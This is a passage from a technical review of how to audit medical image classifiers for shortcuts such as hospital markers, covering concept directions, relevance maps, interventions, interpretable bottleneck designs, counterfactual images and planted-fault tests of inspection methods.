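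The direction used to represent the marker can also be wrong. Suppose the network gives the opacity a weight of 2 and the marker a weight of 0, but the researcher's example images with markers come from sicker patients. On average, those images have 0.4 more marker and 0.2 more opacity than the images without markers. If the researcher uses this average difference as the marker's direction, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.4 for every patient. The marker then gets a TCAV score of 1, although only the opacity affects the network's output. Using the probe's weights as the direction can also mislead, because unrelated signals in the data can distort them. Pahde and colleagues prefer the probe's weights for detecting a concept and the average difference for correcting a network.

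### Concept relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the classifier's score. At each layer it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. Concept relevance propagation follows only the part of the score that passes through one chosen unit or direction, so it gives a separate heatmap for each feature.

In the toy network, tracing the marker's contribution of 1.2 back to the first patient's image highlights only the top-left corner. For an X-ray with both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, separate maps for the two features could show which contributed to the diagnosis.

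Researchers can also use the method to choose better example images for a unit, by picking those in which the unit contributed most to the diagnosis instead of those in which it responded most strongly.

Pahde and colleagues tested maps of this kind on images with artefacts they had inserted, so they knew the right location. For a timestamp on endoscopy images, the map from the best layer of a ResNet50 had 74% of its relevance on the timestamp. For a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, the maps covered little of the inserted area, because the networks responded only to the circle's border. Someone who expected the maps to highlight the whole black area might have concluded that the method had failed.

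Relevance propagation measures a feature's use as its share of the credit for the classifier's score. It doesn't change the network, so the result depends on its rule for dividing credit, as with other attribution methods. To learn what the score would be without the feature, the reviewer has to remove that feature.

### Removing the feature

An intervention has four steps. The researcher chooses a feature, replaces its value with another one, runs the rest of the network again and compares the change with the effect of replacing a control feature. For the first toy patient, setting one feature at a time to zero gives these results:

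| Feature removed | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Hospital marker | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Lung opacity | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Breast tissue (control) | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Removing the marker changes the diagnosis from positive to negative, whether the threshold is 0.5 or the hospital's 0.6. The opacity also matters, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would still call this patient positive without any opacity in the lungs.

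The experiment needs a control because almost any damage to a network may change its output. The control should be about as active as the suspected feature, as the breast-tissue unit is here. If removing ten ordinary features of similar strength changes as many diagnoses as removing the marker feature, the experiment shows only that the network is sensitive to damage.

A researcher should repeat the test on many patients and report the changed diagnoses as well as the average effect. If only 1% of patients have a marker, removing it lowers the average score by 0.012, even though the score for each of those patients falls by 1.2.

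The choice of replacement value can make a feature look more important than it is. Suppose another unit responds to overall brightness, and its mean response is between 0.98 and 1.02 for every patient. It has a weight of 3, and the network's constant is −4 instead of −1, so a patient with a brightness of 1 still scores 1.0. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score to −2.0 and the output to 0.12, which makes brightness look like the most important feature in the network. But no patient has a brightness near zero, and replacing the value with another patient's would change the score by at most 0.12.

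In a deeper network, such a replacement is worse. The later layers never received activations like these in training, so their response may have nothing to do with how they treat real patients. One method that Pahde and colleagues describe avoids zero by moving the activations along the shortcut's direction only until they reach the average for images without the shortcut:

**a**′(*x*) = **a**(*x*) − λ(*x*)**h**

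Here **a** is the list of activations, **h** is the shortcut's direction, and λ(*x*) is the size of the step for that image. This keeps one direction within its normal range, but its combination with the patient's other features may still be unusual.

Redundant features cause the opposite error. Suppose two units both respond to the marker, each with a mean of 0.4, and the network adds 3 times the larger response to the score. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 1.0, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither has an effect. Removing both lowers the score to −0.2. Such redundancy may be why the melanoma network that Dreyer and colleagues audited still reacted to artefacts after they removed 40 suspicious units.

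A large effect from a realistic replacement is strong evidence that the classifier uses the feature. Finding no effect for one unit is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may encode the same information elsewhere.

### Searching thousands of concepts

All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular feature. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for candidate features in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They studied models that take images and text as input and generate text, and prompted them to classify skin lesions as malignant or not. Their concepts included the 20,000 most common English words, plus specialist terms.

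A version of CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. For each word, the software then fits a direction in the model's activations and measures how a step along it changes the probability of "malignant". It repeats this on resampled sets of images and keeps the words with a statistically significant effect. With 20,000 words, the correction for multiple tests requires a *p*-value below 0.0000025. That threshold is less strict than it appears, because the test treats resamples of the same images as independent data.

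The group tested the method on synthetic pictures of shapes, where they controlled which features predicted the label. In the hardest version, a feature that had counted against the label in training appeared together with the label in the test images. Their method correctly gave the feature a negative effect in 92% of trials, while a method that only correlated features with the model's answers did so in 18%. A hospital could easily face the same situation if its markers appear with pneumonia more often than those in the training data did. The ranking failed on features defined by position, such as left and right, which are easy to see on a heatmap.

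In OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an openly available model, two of the words that raised the probability of malignancy were "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that activated these directions most strongly showed blue and purple skin markings rather than tattoos or bleeding. Winkler and colleagues had found that an approved melanoma classifier used such markings as a shortcut.

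To confirm that the feature drives the diagnosis, Janizek and colleagues added four purple dots to computer-generated pictures of healthy skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on lighter skin only when it didn't. A certificate for such a model would therefore have to specify the prompt as well as the weights, since changing the prompt can change whether the dots affect the diagnosis for some patients.

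The study does not try to suppress the shortcut. It also found that a face or scalp in the background lowered the predicted probability of malignancy. A direction named "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and monitoring leads, affected whether a model classified a chest radiograph as abnormal. Most of the names were slightly wrong, and the group presents the ranking as a source of hypotheses for people to test.

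### Suppressing a known shortcut

Pahde and colleagues went on to suppress shortcuts and measured the results. They planted a shortcut in each of three image collections: a black circle on 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp on 10% of endoscopy images with disease, and extra brightness on 10% of radiographs with an enlarged heart. They then trained several networks and tested them on images from every class with the artefact added. When every test image had the circle, a ResNet50 classified 85% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, compared with 2% on clean images.

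They found the shortcuts by looking for outliers, either images that the network classified unusually or units that it used unusually. At least one of their methods exposed each shortcut, but no single method exposed them all. The brightness was easy to find by grouping images but hard by grouping units. In a fourth dataset, of heart tracings, the group had planted noise in half of the cases of one disease, and the affected cases were so common that they looked normal. A person also has to decide whether an outlier is a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.

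The table shows the ResNet50's accuracy when every test image contains the shortcut, with its accuracy on clean images in brackets. "Direction removed" means shifting activations along the shortcut's direction, without retraining. "Penalty" means further training that penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction.

| Planted shortcut | No correction | Direction removed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
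| Circle (skin) | 28% (87%) | 59% (82%) | 76% (86%) |
| Timestamp (endoscopy) | 62% (97%) | 92% (83%) | 96% (97%) |
| Brightness (chest) | 44% (81%) | 76% (72%) | 79% (82%) |

These large improvements are good evidence that the directions encoded much of the shortcut. Removing a direction also lowered accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the direction contained useful information too. The drop was much larger in a VGG16 network, where accuracy on clean skin images fell from 85% to 42%. Applying the correction only to images that seemed to contain the circle brought accuracy back to 84%.

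The results for a vision transformer are more troubling. The penalty reduced its measured sensitivity to all three shortcuts to 0.00, but its accuracy on images with the shortcuts barely changed:

| Planted shortcut | Sensitivity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.47 → 0.00 | 27% → 31% |
| Timestamp | 0.45 → 0.00 | 42% → 42% |
| Brightness | 0.38 → 0.00 | 25% → 31% |

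A reviewer who saw only the sensitivities would have concluded that the shortcuts were gone. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possibility is that the network kept using the same cue through a different direction. Training that penalised reliance on the artefact's pixels did weaken the shortcuts, raising accuracy to 59% for the circle and 54% for the timestamp.

All of these before-and-after figures come from planted shortcuts, so the group could make a perfect test set by adding the artefact to any image. Real pacemakers and rulers are harder to add convincingly, so a developer who claims to have removed a classifier's reliance on one will usually have weaker evidence.

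### Building the concepts in

A developer could avoid some of this testing by building a classifier whose reasoning is visible from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that an explanation added afterwards cannot match a black-box model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. Wherever the two differ, the explanation is wrong about the model. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, and concluded that developers should use them for high-stakes decisions.

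Her argument is easiest to apply to tables of patient data, where every column already has a meaning. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so an interpretable image classifier needs an intermediate step that doctors can understand.

In a concept bottleneck model, that step is a list of named findings. One part of the network predicts the findings from the image, such as "opacity: 0.8", and a simple second part computes the diagnosis from those numbers alone. A doctor can check and correct each finding. A prototype network instead compares parts of the image with typical examples learned in training and adds up the similarities. Rudin helped develop an influential early version. If one of the learned examples is a hospital marker, a reviewer may recognise it.

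Neither design guarantees that the intermediate step means what its name suggests. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) cites earlier work showing that graded concept scores can leak information about the diagnosis. Suppose a bottleneck scores opacity as 0.8 when it is present and 0.2 when it is absent, but adds 0.1 whenever the image contains a hospital marker. Every score stays on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept appears 100% accurate. If the second part gives opacity a weight of 12, the marker adds 1.2 to the diagnostic score, as in the original toy network. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak but also discard the difference between faint and dense haze.

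Medical concept labels are also expensive, so some newer bottlenecks use a vision-language model to score the concepts. Huang and colleagues found that MedSigLIP, a medical model of this kind, could detect only 4 of 30 concepts describing bone-marrow cells. Another design adds a second path around the bottleneck to recover lost accuracy. That path accounted for 35% to 79% of the margin between diagnoses, so the named concepts could explain only part of the decision.

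### A bottleneck that adds up exactly

DDxBasis, the group's own design, uses no concept labels. It builds on the DINOv3 encoder and leaves its weights unchanged. At each of the encoder's 12 layers, 12 learned concepts compete for regions of the image, making 144 concepts in total. Each concept gets a presence value between 0 and 1. To score a diagnosis, the classifier multiplies each presence value by a weight of zero or more specific to that diagnosis, then sums the products and adds a constant.

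A sum of 144 terms is too long for a doctor to check, so training also sorts the concepts into four to six axes. Each axis contrasts two groups of findings, much as a doctor weighs one diagnosis against another. Because every concept's contribution goes to the axes in full, the axes add up exactly to the original score:

score for *k* = Σⱼ (evidence from axis *j* for *k*) + constant

DDxBasis supports Rudin's view that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate. Its balanced accuracy on skin images (the average sensitivity across diagnoses) was 86.1%, compared with 85.3% to 87.5% for the best published specialised models, though test conditions differed. Two older prototype methods using the same unchanged encoder did worse than a simpler, less interpretable classifier in 8 of 10 comparisons. On chest radiographs, DDxBasis was still 1.0 to 3.1 points behind the specialised models.

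To test for shortcuts, Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanoma images in the training set and 5% of the others. In the test set, they put the dot on images of the other diagnoses instead, which lowered accuracy by 25.1 points. The dot's influence was spread over 12 of the 144 concepts, but 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma came from one end of a single axis. MedSigLIP labeled that end "a green dot".

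| Share of training images with the dot | Accuracy before removing the axis | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of melanomas, 5% of others | 58.1% | 78.0% |
| 80% of melanomas, 10% of others | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The group also ran the control experiment, and removing the best of the other axes lowered accuracy by about one point. This is good evidence that the classifier used this axis to detect the dot. But removing the axis only partly repaired the classifier. It recovered about 20 of the 25 points lost to the stronger shortcut, but only 5.2 of the 11.5 lost to the weaker one. The rest of the effect must have come through other axes.

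Huang and colleagues also found a real shortcut. One axis for chest radiographs followed the direction of the X-ray beam, which differs between standing patients and sicker patients in bed. The classifier's AUROC was 0.88 when the beam direction was consistent with the diagnosis and 0.66 when it suggested the opposite. They did not correct the shortcut, but suggested better data and retraining.

All the evidence is somewhere in the sum, so in that sense the group is right that "a shortcut's evidence cannot hide from the concept basis". But an axis can mix opacity and marker just as a unit can, and a reviewer might still call it "opacity". The group searched for shortcuts by comparing the axes with recorded facts such as the beam direction, so a cue that nobody recorded could remain in an axis with a clinical name. Vision-language models proposed many of the names, and no clinicians have yet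 checked them without knowing the expected answer.

The axes were similar when the group trained the system with different seeds, which one can't assume of sparse autoencoders. But this agreement came from an extra training term that rewards it. Without the term, the worst-matched axis had a correlation of only 0.19 between runs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the axes reflect something natural in the classifier than it would be if it had arisen without the term.

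### Training a classifier to give good explanations

Some developers keep an ordinary network but train it to produce explanations that people like. A radiologist might outline the lungs, for example, and the training procedure would then penalise heat outside the outline. The total loss has two parts:

*L* = *L*(diagnosis) + λ*L*(explanation)

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what a network relies on. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the item, or a tint over the whole image. The images are not medical, but the square resembles a hospital marker, and the tint resembles a scanner's brightness or contrast setting.

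Researchers compared losses applied to the heatmap with a simpler use of the same outlines, in which the network also trains on images showing only the clothing. They assigned the shortcuts at random in the test images, so relying on the shortcuts no longer helped.

| Training method | Largest average gain |
|---|---|
| Losses on the heatmap: share of heat on the clothing | 14 points |
| Losses on the heatmap: accuracy | 1.6 points |
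| Training on clothing alone: accuracy | 4.8 points |

The heatmaps improved much more than the behaviour did. Even the accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the group chose each method's strength, λ, by accuracy on the same kind of test.

To test use more directly, they showed each network either the clothing alone or the shortcut alone and compared its accuracy on the two. Training on clothing alone produced the clearest shift away from the shortcut when the shortcut was a square or a strongly linked background. It worked less well for the tint, which remains on the clothing after everything else is removed. Cropping a chest radiograph to the lungs would likewise leave the scanner's contrast in the image.

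In one case, where a corner square nearly always matched the label, combining all the methods seemed to work. Accuracy rose, the network relied more on the clothing, and the heatmaps shifted towards it. But the heatmaps also became less accurate at showing which pixels affected the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training had changed the explanation more than the network's behaviour.

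They don't reject the approach, and they cite work in which explanations based on known physical causes were useful targets. But a measurement is much weaker evidence once a developer has trained the network to improve it. The vision transformer with a sensitivity of 0.00 is a medical example of this problem. A reviewer should ask which explanations and sensitivities the training procedure optimised, and base the use claim on tests that the procedure did not optimise.

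## Reading altered images that change the diagnosis

Counterfactual images can point to features that nobody has thought to test. A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, altered slightly so that the classifier gives a different diagnosis. If software lightens a mole and the classifier's answer changes from malignant to benign, the mole's darkness probably mattered. A dermatologist can compare the two versions without knowing about units or activations.

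### Close, realistic and on target

The software is usually a generator, a second network that takes an image and a target score and returns an altered image. In a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, the generator learns to make images that look real, stay close to the original and get the target score from the classifier. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used an improved version to audit melanoma classifiers. Their generator minimises a loss with a part for each requirement:

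*L* = *L*(realism) + 3 *L*(closeness) + *L*(score)

The realism part comes from a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The score part measures the gap between the target and the classifier's output. The closeness part is

*L*(closeness) = ‖*x* − *G*(*x*, *c*₀)‖₁ + ‖*x* − *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *c*₀)‖₁

Here *G*(*x*, *c*) is the altered version of image *x* for target *c*, *c*₀ is the score *x* already has, and the bars stand for the total difference between pixels. The first term is small if the generator leaves an image unchanged when its score already matches the target. The second is small if the generator can undo its own changes.

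Each requirement can distort what a doctor sees. The first toy patient has a score of 1.0, which gives an output of 0.73. A generator that makes the smallest total change needed to bring the output below the hospital's threshold of 0.6 has to lower the score by 0.6, to 0.4. It could do this by reducing either the mean marker response by 0.2 or the mean opacity by 0.3, so it fades the marker by half and leaves the lungs unchanged. A doctor comparing the two images would correctly conclude that the marker matters, but would see no sign that the opacity matters too.

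Requiring realistic images can instead hide the marker's influence. If all the X-rays used to train the discriminator show bright metal markers, the discriminator will classify a half-faded one as fake. The generator then has to reduce the lung opacity, and the doctor sees only the lungs clearing, which is what a developer would want a reviewer to see.

Requiring realistic images can also introduce changes that don't affect the classifier's score. In the original method, the discriminator compared each altered image with real images that already had the target score. If most high-scoring X-rays came from women, the generator might add breast tissue to make its images more typical, even if the classifier gave breast tissue a weight of 0. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare altered images with real images of every score. This removes that source of irrelevant changes,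 but attributes that nearly always occur together in real images may still change together.

The score requirement is a problem because a classifier can respond to differences that are too faint to see. The original publication gave closeness a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight step by step until they could see the changes, ending at 3. How much a doctor can see in these images therefore depends partly on a weight the researchers chose.

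### An audit of five melanoma classifiers

DeGrave had also led the COVID-19 shortcut study. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the dermatology audit in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, but the figures below are from the preprint.

The group audited five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier from its original training data, and ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier whose later version received approval in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps, and the group extracted their networks from the installation files. The fifth was a smaller copy of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma contest. Training a generator requires passing gradients through the classifier, so an auditor needs its weights. Developers of other prominent classifiers declined to share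 their weights.

The images came from two collections, one of 20,260 dermoscopic images and one of 889 clinical photographs taken with ordinary cameras. All showed either melanomas or harmless growths that resemble them. The group trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and collection, ten in all, and training each one took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

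For each original image, a generator produced a pair of altered versions for each of five classifiers, one meant to be classified as benign and the other as malignant. The group kept an original only if all five pairs passed a check for visible artefacts and the two versions in each pair fell on opposite sides of the threshold. They used 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals, which gave 960 pairs, or 1,920 altered images.

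Two dermatologists, both co-authors, read the pairs in random order without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had called malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, after which the group turned the common descriptions into a menu that the readers could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each reader roughly 24 hours.

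| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| Atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines) | Towards malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones |
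| Prominent grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images |

Dermatologists also use the first three attributes as signs of melanoma. A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to something clinically meaningful. ModelDerm's exception is less worrying because its developers trained it only on clinical photographs.

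The group found no literature establishing hair, skin grooves or pinkness as signs that dermatologists commonly use. Hair and grooves may still be informative, because both can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and grooves can also reflect a patient's age or sun exposure. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the dermatologists, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes counted towards malignancy in clinical photographs, but not why it usually counted against malignancy in dermoscopic images.

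Relying on colour balance is harder to defend. Pinkness often extended over the whole image, and DeGrave says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that it could come from lighting or the camera's colour settings. The contest classifier also responded to darker images and cooler colours. A heatmap would probably not reveal any of this, because a lesion's colour, darkness and texture all occupy the same pixels.

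Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference in the clinical photographs. It was most prominent for the contest classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. We can't tell from the pairs whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to shadow and exposure, because a generator may blend the two. Either would be a problem, because many cameras reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin, so even a classifier that responded only to lighting could diagnose patients with dark skin differently.

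The group also used the pairs to examine individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It made the same error on another lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Each counts as one false alarm, but the second is much more worrying because smooth surrounding skin is no reason to suspect a melanoma.

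### Changing only the colour

To check one of these findings without a generator, the group shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount and reran the classifiers, repeating this for a range of hues. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as expected from the pairs. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because the test changed a single known property of real images.

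It also shows why the number of pairs in which an attribute differs does not measure the size of its effect. The readers noted a difference in pinkness most often for the contest classifier, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs. Yet DeepDerm had the largest average response to the colour shift, a fall of 0.17 in its output. (The classifiers' outputs are not on a common scale, so the 0.17 is not a strict ranking either.)

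The frequency depends not only on the attribute's effect but also on how many images it is relevant to, how readily the generator changes it and how easily a reader notices it. A slight darkening that barely moves the score could appear in most pairs. A cue present in only 1% of photographs might reverse the diagnosis every time, but a sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no example of it. The generator could add the cue to other photographs if its training data included enough examples for it to learn to draw the cue. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit reveals little about rare features, such as patches. The blue plaster that Dreyer and colleagues found in their melanoma audit may be such a cue.

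### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) alters images without using the classifier. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short text prompt such as "edema". The software adds random noise to the X-ray, and a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, removes the noise while following the prompt. The noise is weak enough that most of the patient's anatomy is preserved. The reviewer can then run the original and edited X-rays through any classifier and compare the scores, as they might after changing a feature inside the classifier.

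The group first checked the image editor. They used it to add eight findings, one at a time, to each of 100 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital, which gave 800 images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 without seeing the prompts, and they judged 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. For six of the findings, including pneumonia, edema and an enlarged heart, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The group dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the editor added them less reliably.

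They then tested four publicly available chest models. They converted each model's scores to percentiles of its scores on a whole collection of X-rays and measured the median change after an edit. Adding one finding also raised the scores for findings that the group had not requested. The effect was especially strong in ELIXR-B, a Google model, whose scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. Of the other two models, both of which used the DenseNet-121 design, the one trained on four collections reacted strongly to several findings, while the one trained only on NIH images reacted less.

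Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for others. Perhaps the models learned that sick patients tend to have several findings at once. It is less clear whether this would cause wrong diagnoses. Only 0.3% of the group's NIH images showed a hernia, so a hernia score could rise from the 20th percentile to the 78th and still be far below any sensible threshold for diagnosing one.

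More seriously, the editor often added an enlarged heart that the prompt didn't mention. The readers found one in 92% of the images made with the prompt "edema" and in 35% to 50% of those made for each of the other findings. The 92% figure makes medical sense, since a failing heart often causes edema. But a hernia or a lung mass should not enlarge the heart. If a classifier raised its score for an enlarged heart in the images where the editor had added one, the higher score would be correct.

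Using the median limits this confound. If 40% of the images gained an enlarged heart and the other hearts stayed exactly the same, the median change in a perfect classifier's output would be zero, so a large rise would need another explanation. However, the editor may have enlarged the other hearts slightly, too little for a reader to record but enough to shift the median.

The editing itself may also have affected the scores. The group compared edited X-rays with unedited originals, so any trace of the editing counts as an effect of the added finding. ELIXR-B and Ark+ both tended to predict edema whichever finding the group added. The models might have learned a shortcut, or the editor might have left a faint haze over the lungs. Running the same X-rays through the editor with a prompt for no finding would help separate these explanations.

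The 93% figure does not rule out such traces. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, as the group acknowledges, so we don't know how many of those they would have called artificial. Notes were also optional, and an image counted as realistic unless the reader wrote that it looked artificial. Even if an image does look real to a radiologist, that is fairly weak evidence that it has no traces a classifier could respond to. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* reports that radiologists seldom detected synthetic X-rays shown in isolation, and a classifier may respond to something they missed.

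Cooke and colleagues also used the editor to train a new classifier on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. On new NIH images, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.19 higher than the existing NIH-trained classifier's, depending on the finding. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it was 0.01 to 0.11 higher for five findings and 0.01 lower for lung masses.

The new classifier relied much less on one finding as evidence for another, but it now tended to score a finding too low when another was present, because each edit had added only one finding. A patient with both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs might therefore get too low a score for each.

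### Whether an altered image has to look real

Both groups worked hard to make their images realistic. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that clinical plausibility is "not a prerequisite for model auditing". If a small change that looks nothing like a tumour makes a classifier detect one, an audit should expose it, and a generator trained to produce realistic images might not. They also object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. When an altered image shows a darker lesion, the darkening may come from the classifier's decision rule or from the generator itself.

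Their method, which needs no generator, starts with images that the classifier labels positive. It covers different parts of each image and reruns the classifier until it finds a small set of pixels that is enough for the positive diagnosis. In the version that worked best, removing those pixels must also change the diagnosis.

When the classifier calls a new image negative, the software finds the most similar positive image and takes the brightness values from its set of pixels. It places a small rectangle on the new image and moves the values inside it, one step at a time, towards those from the positive image. After each step it runs the classifier again. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the software tries a larger rectangle, and it stops once the image has changed too much. The same inputs always give the same result, and a doctor can choose where to put the rectangle.

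Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. Edits that stayed within a set distance of the original image changed the diagnosis for 85% of the scans and 67% of the skin images, though one measure of distance had a looser limit for the skin images. Two generative methods did worse at these distances. One produced altered images that all looked much alike, and the other sometimes returned a completely different lesion.

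These failures support the worry about generators, but the comparison put them at some disadvantage. Both ran on default settings, and the skin collection had only 1,250 images, which is very few for training a generator. When the group allowed larger changes, both generators changed more skin diagnoses than the new method did. The comparison did not include DeGrave and colleagues' generator.

The new method's edits depend on which positive images are available to borrow from. The edits also begin as small rectangles, so the method is badly suited to finding a cue that covers the whole image, such as colour balance. Clinicians have not yet tested whether the edited images are useful.

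I think the disagreement is partly about what "plausible" means. Pen marks aren't evidence of cancer, but they appear in real photographs, and Winkler and colleagues showed that they can cause false alarms. An audit that allowed only changes resembling disease would miss this problem. By contrast, a grey rectangle in the middle of a brain scan may change the diagnosis without revealing any risk to patients, because no scanner produces such an image. An altered image is relevant to certification if a similar image could reach the classifier in its intended use.

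### From a pair of images to a claim

A counterfactual pair gives only provisional support for the claim that a classifier uses a particular attribute, because several attributes usually change at once. The colour test isolated one attribute, but DeGrave and colleagues note that existing tools cannot reliably add or remove an atypical pigment network without altering anything else. The pairs are therefore the only evidence for most of the clinically meaningful attributes in their audit, which are the ones a developer would most want to cite.

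The pairs are more useful for challenging an exclusion claim than for supporting one. If pinker lighting changes a classifier's scores, a developer who wants approval for use with ordinary phone cameras has to show that the effect is harmless. Finding no such cue is weaker evidence, because the readers could record only what they noticed and could describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have kept the readers from seeing patterns peculiar to the networks. When the researchers retrained the generators, the new pairs differed in the same attributes, so the findings are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But generators of the same design, trained on the same photographs, may all miss the same cue.

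Sensible reasons also don't guarantee accurate diagnoses. On both kinds of image, the dermatologists' judgments about which version in a pair looked more malignant matched Scanoma's output most closely, yet other classifiers were better at separating melanomas from their look-alikes. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which included many patients with dark skin and did not overlap with any classifier's training data.

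## Measuring how often inspection finds a planted fault

Heatmaps, named units, interventions and altered images have each exposed at least one shortcut, but these successes don't show how many shortcuts the methods miss. When an inspection finds nothing, we can't tell whether the classifier has no shortcuts or the method missed them.

A reviewer needs to know two rates for an inspection method, just as for a diagnostic test. The detection rate is the share of faulty classifiers that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound classifiers that it flags.

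### Building faulty classifiers on purpose

To measure how often inspection finds a fault, researchers need classifiers whose faults they already know. They choose a cue, such as a hospital marker, and add it to the training images of one diagnosis only. They train one classifier on these images and another on unaltered ones, and check by experiment that only the first relies on the cue. An inspector who doesn't know which is which then examines both. The researchers repeat this enough times to count how many planted faults the inspector caught and how many sound classifiers the inspector wrongly flagged.

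Pahde and colleagues and Huang and colleagues knew which shortcuts they had planted, so their studies don't provide such rates. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out to test inspection without that knowledge. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

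The researchers trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand radiographs into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty, using 12,282 training images; grading arthritis in knee radiographs from 0 to 4, using 5,778 training images; and recognising ten breeds of dog. The planted cue was a tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For each faulty network, the cue marked a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, starting from different random weights.

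To confirm that a network relied on its cue, they calculated a spurious score. If *j* is the class that the cue marked in training, the score is

P(prediction with the cue = *j*, given that the prediction without the cue ≠ *j*)

Suppose a network assigns 200 hand radiographs to stages other than "before puberty", and it reclassifies 180 of them as "before puberty" when the group adds the tag. The score is then 180/200 = 0.90. The group counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class.

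### What the explanations revealed

The group tested heatmaps, concept activation (TCAV) and training-image ranking. Training-image ranking estimates which training images most affect the network's answer for a new image. If the network recognises a hand by its tag, the top-ranked training images should have tags too.

For the heatmaps, the group used three measures of reliability, each based on the similarity between two maps. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated random images score close to 0. The group treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

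| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty network on images with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue alone | The method can confirm a cue that the reviewer suspects |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal networks on images without the cue | Ordinary images give the reviewer no warning |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal networks on images with the cue | The method may implicate the cue in a sound network |

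A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the cue. The middle column of the table below shows this variant, and the other two columns show known-signal detection. All figures are for the hand radiographs.

| Heatmap method | Tag, faulty network | Tag, normal network | Blur, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
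| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag in faulty networks, but they also highlighted it in normal networks, whose predictions hardly ever changed when the group added the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears to be. All four methods failed on the blur, even though the group assumed that the reviewer was looking for it. The group did not test Grad-CAM or class activation maps.

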